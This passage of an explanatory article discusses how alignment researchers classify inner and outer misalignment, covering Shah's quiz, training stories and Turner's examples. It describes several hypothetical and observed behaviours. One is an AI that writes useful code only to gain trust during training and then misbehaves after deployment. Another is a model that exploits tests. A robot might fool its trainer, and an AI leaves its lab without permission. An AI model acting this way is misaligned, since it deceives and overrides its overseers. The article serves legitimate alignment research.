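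Turner had said he would become more pessimistic about his approach if, within about a year, it had not led to experimental findings that nobody would have made without it. The perfect-labels experiment may have produced such a finding, but he and his colleagues published it almost three years later, and it gives his view only limited support.

Another proposal keeps two steps but drops the requirement that the model adopt the objective. Developers would specify the reward correctly, then make sure the policy earns close to the highest possible reward in deployment as well as in training. Like the broad use of "inner alignment", this second step covers failures caused only by incompetence.

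### Why researchers sort the same failure differently

Shah gave a short quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first scenario, an AI writes changes to a company's software, and programmers reward it when they accept a change. During training, they always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After deployment, the AI forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment.

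The second scenario is the same, except that the AI knew it was in training and wrote useful changes only to win the programmers' trust. Nearly everyone called this inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds detail to the first, so if the second is clearly an inner failure, the first can't clearly be an outer one.

One difficulty is deciding what the objective was. It could have been the usefulness of a change, as judged by a programmer, or the chance that a programmer would accept it. To choose between them, we have to ask what reward the programmers would have given in a situation that never occurred in training. In CoinRun, a program computes the reward, so there is little doubt about what it would have been in such a situation.

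A commenter on the quiz preferred to look only at the rewards actually given in training, which makes both scenarios inner failures. The commenter added that the terms "inner" and "outer" stop being meaningful once the reward also depends on the AI's thoughts.

The model that exploited tests after training on honest answers shows how much depends on the rule:

| Question used to sort the failure | Verdict | Reason |
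|---|---|---|
| Would the grader have rejected the bad behaviour? | Inner | The judge was there to reject exploits |
| Did training reward any bad programs? | Inner | The programs kept for training were honest |
| Did training reward any bad reasoning? | Outer | About a third of the kept replies stated an intention to pass the tests, one of which was wrong |
| What mainly caused the failure? | Unclear | The reasoning and the deleted instructions both seem to have contributed |
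| Did an internal objective differ from the training objective? | Neither | Nobody has shown that the model had one |

Shah recommends using the ideas of outer and inner alignment to plan, rather than to classify failures as one or the other. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the model behaves badly and fix that behavior. For the test-exploiting model, the first step would require deciding whether to grade the reasoning. The third would mean trying the model on new problems without the instructions that encouraged exploits, where the exploits would show up whether they were classified as outer or inner failures.

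A contributor to *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* likewise distinguishes using the two terms to name dangers from using them to name steps in a plan. Developers can deal with a danger without completing the step of the same name. For example, they can use AI control to try to prevent harm from models that may have bad goals, without first giving those models good ones.

### Training stories

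Hubinger's alternative is to write a "training story". It consists of a training goal, which describes how the desired model would work internally, and a training rationale, which explains why training would produce that model and not another. The two-step plan is one of many possible training stories, and its goal is always a model that optimises for the reward function. Turner quotes Hubinger as saying that presuming this goal was probably the biggest mistake in the original terminology.

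The goal in a training story for the programming experiment might be a model that works out what the user needs and writes that program even when a test disagrees. The rationale would be that every training example contains an honest program. Writing this down exposes a gap, because a model that begins by planning to pass the tests can also produce an honest program. The rationale would have to explain why training would not make such planning more common. There was good reason to expect that it might, since the answers came from a model told to pass the tests.

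Writing a training story doesn't supply the missing explanation, though. Before the experiment, many people might have accepted "all the programs are honest" as a sufficient rationale. A training story makes that assumption easier to see and test, but someone still has to question it.

A story can also succeed with a grader that is far from perfect. Turner imagines a robot that solves mazes with a gold coin at the end, while a trainer watches through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching the coin. The robot could fool the trainer by putting a fake picture on the glass, but it has no reason to do so if it has come to want gold coins. Turner wrote an imagined dialogue with Hubinger about this, which Hubinger called a reasonable picture of his views. In it, Hubinger's side agrees that the trainer doesn't strictly have to be impossible to fool, but expects that developers would need more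 rewards to rule out other goals, such as silver coins, and to discourage deception.

Looking for bad behaviour and penalising it, as in the last step of Shah's plan, also needs a rationale. Turner describes an AI that cares about people and must not leave its laboratory without permission. To test it, developers make it believe that someone outside will die if it waits to ask for permission. It leaves, and they penalise it. The penalty is correct by their rule, but the update may make the AI less willing to help someone who is dying.
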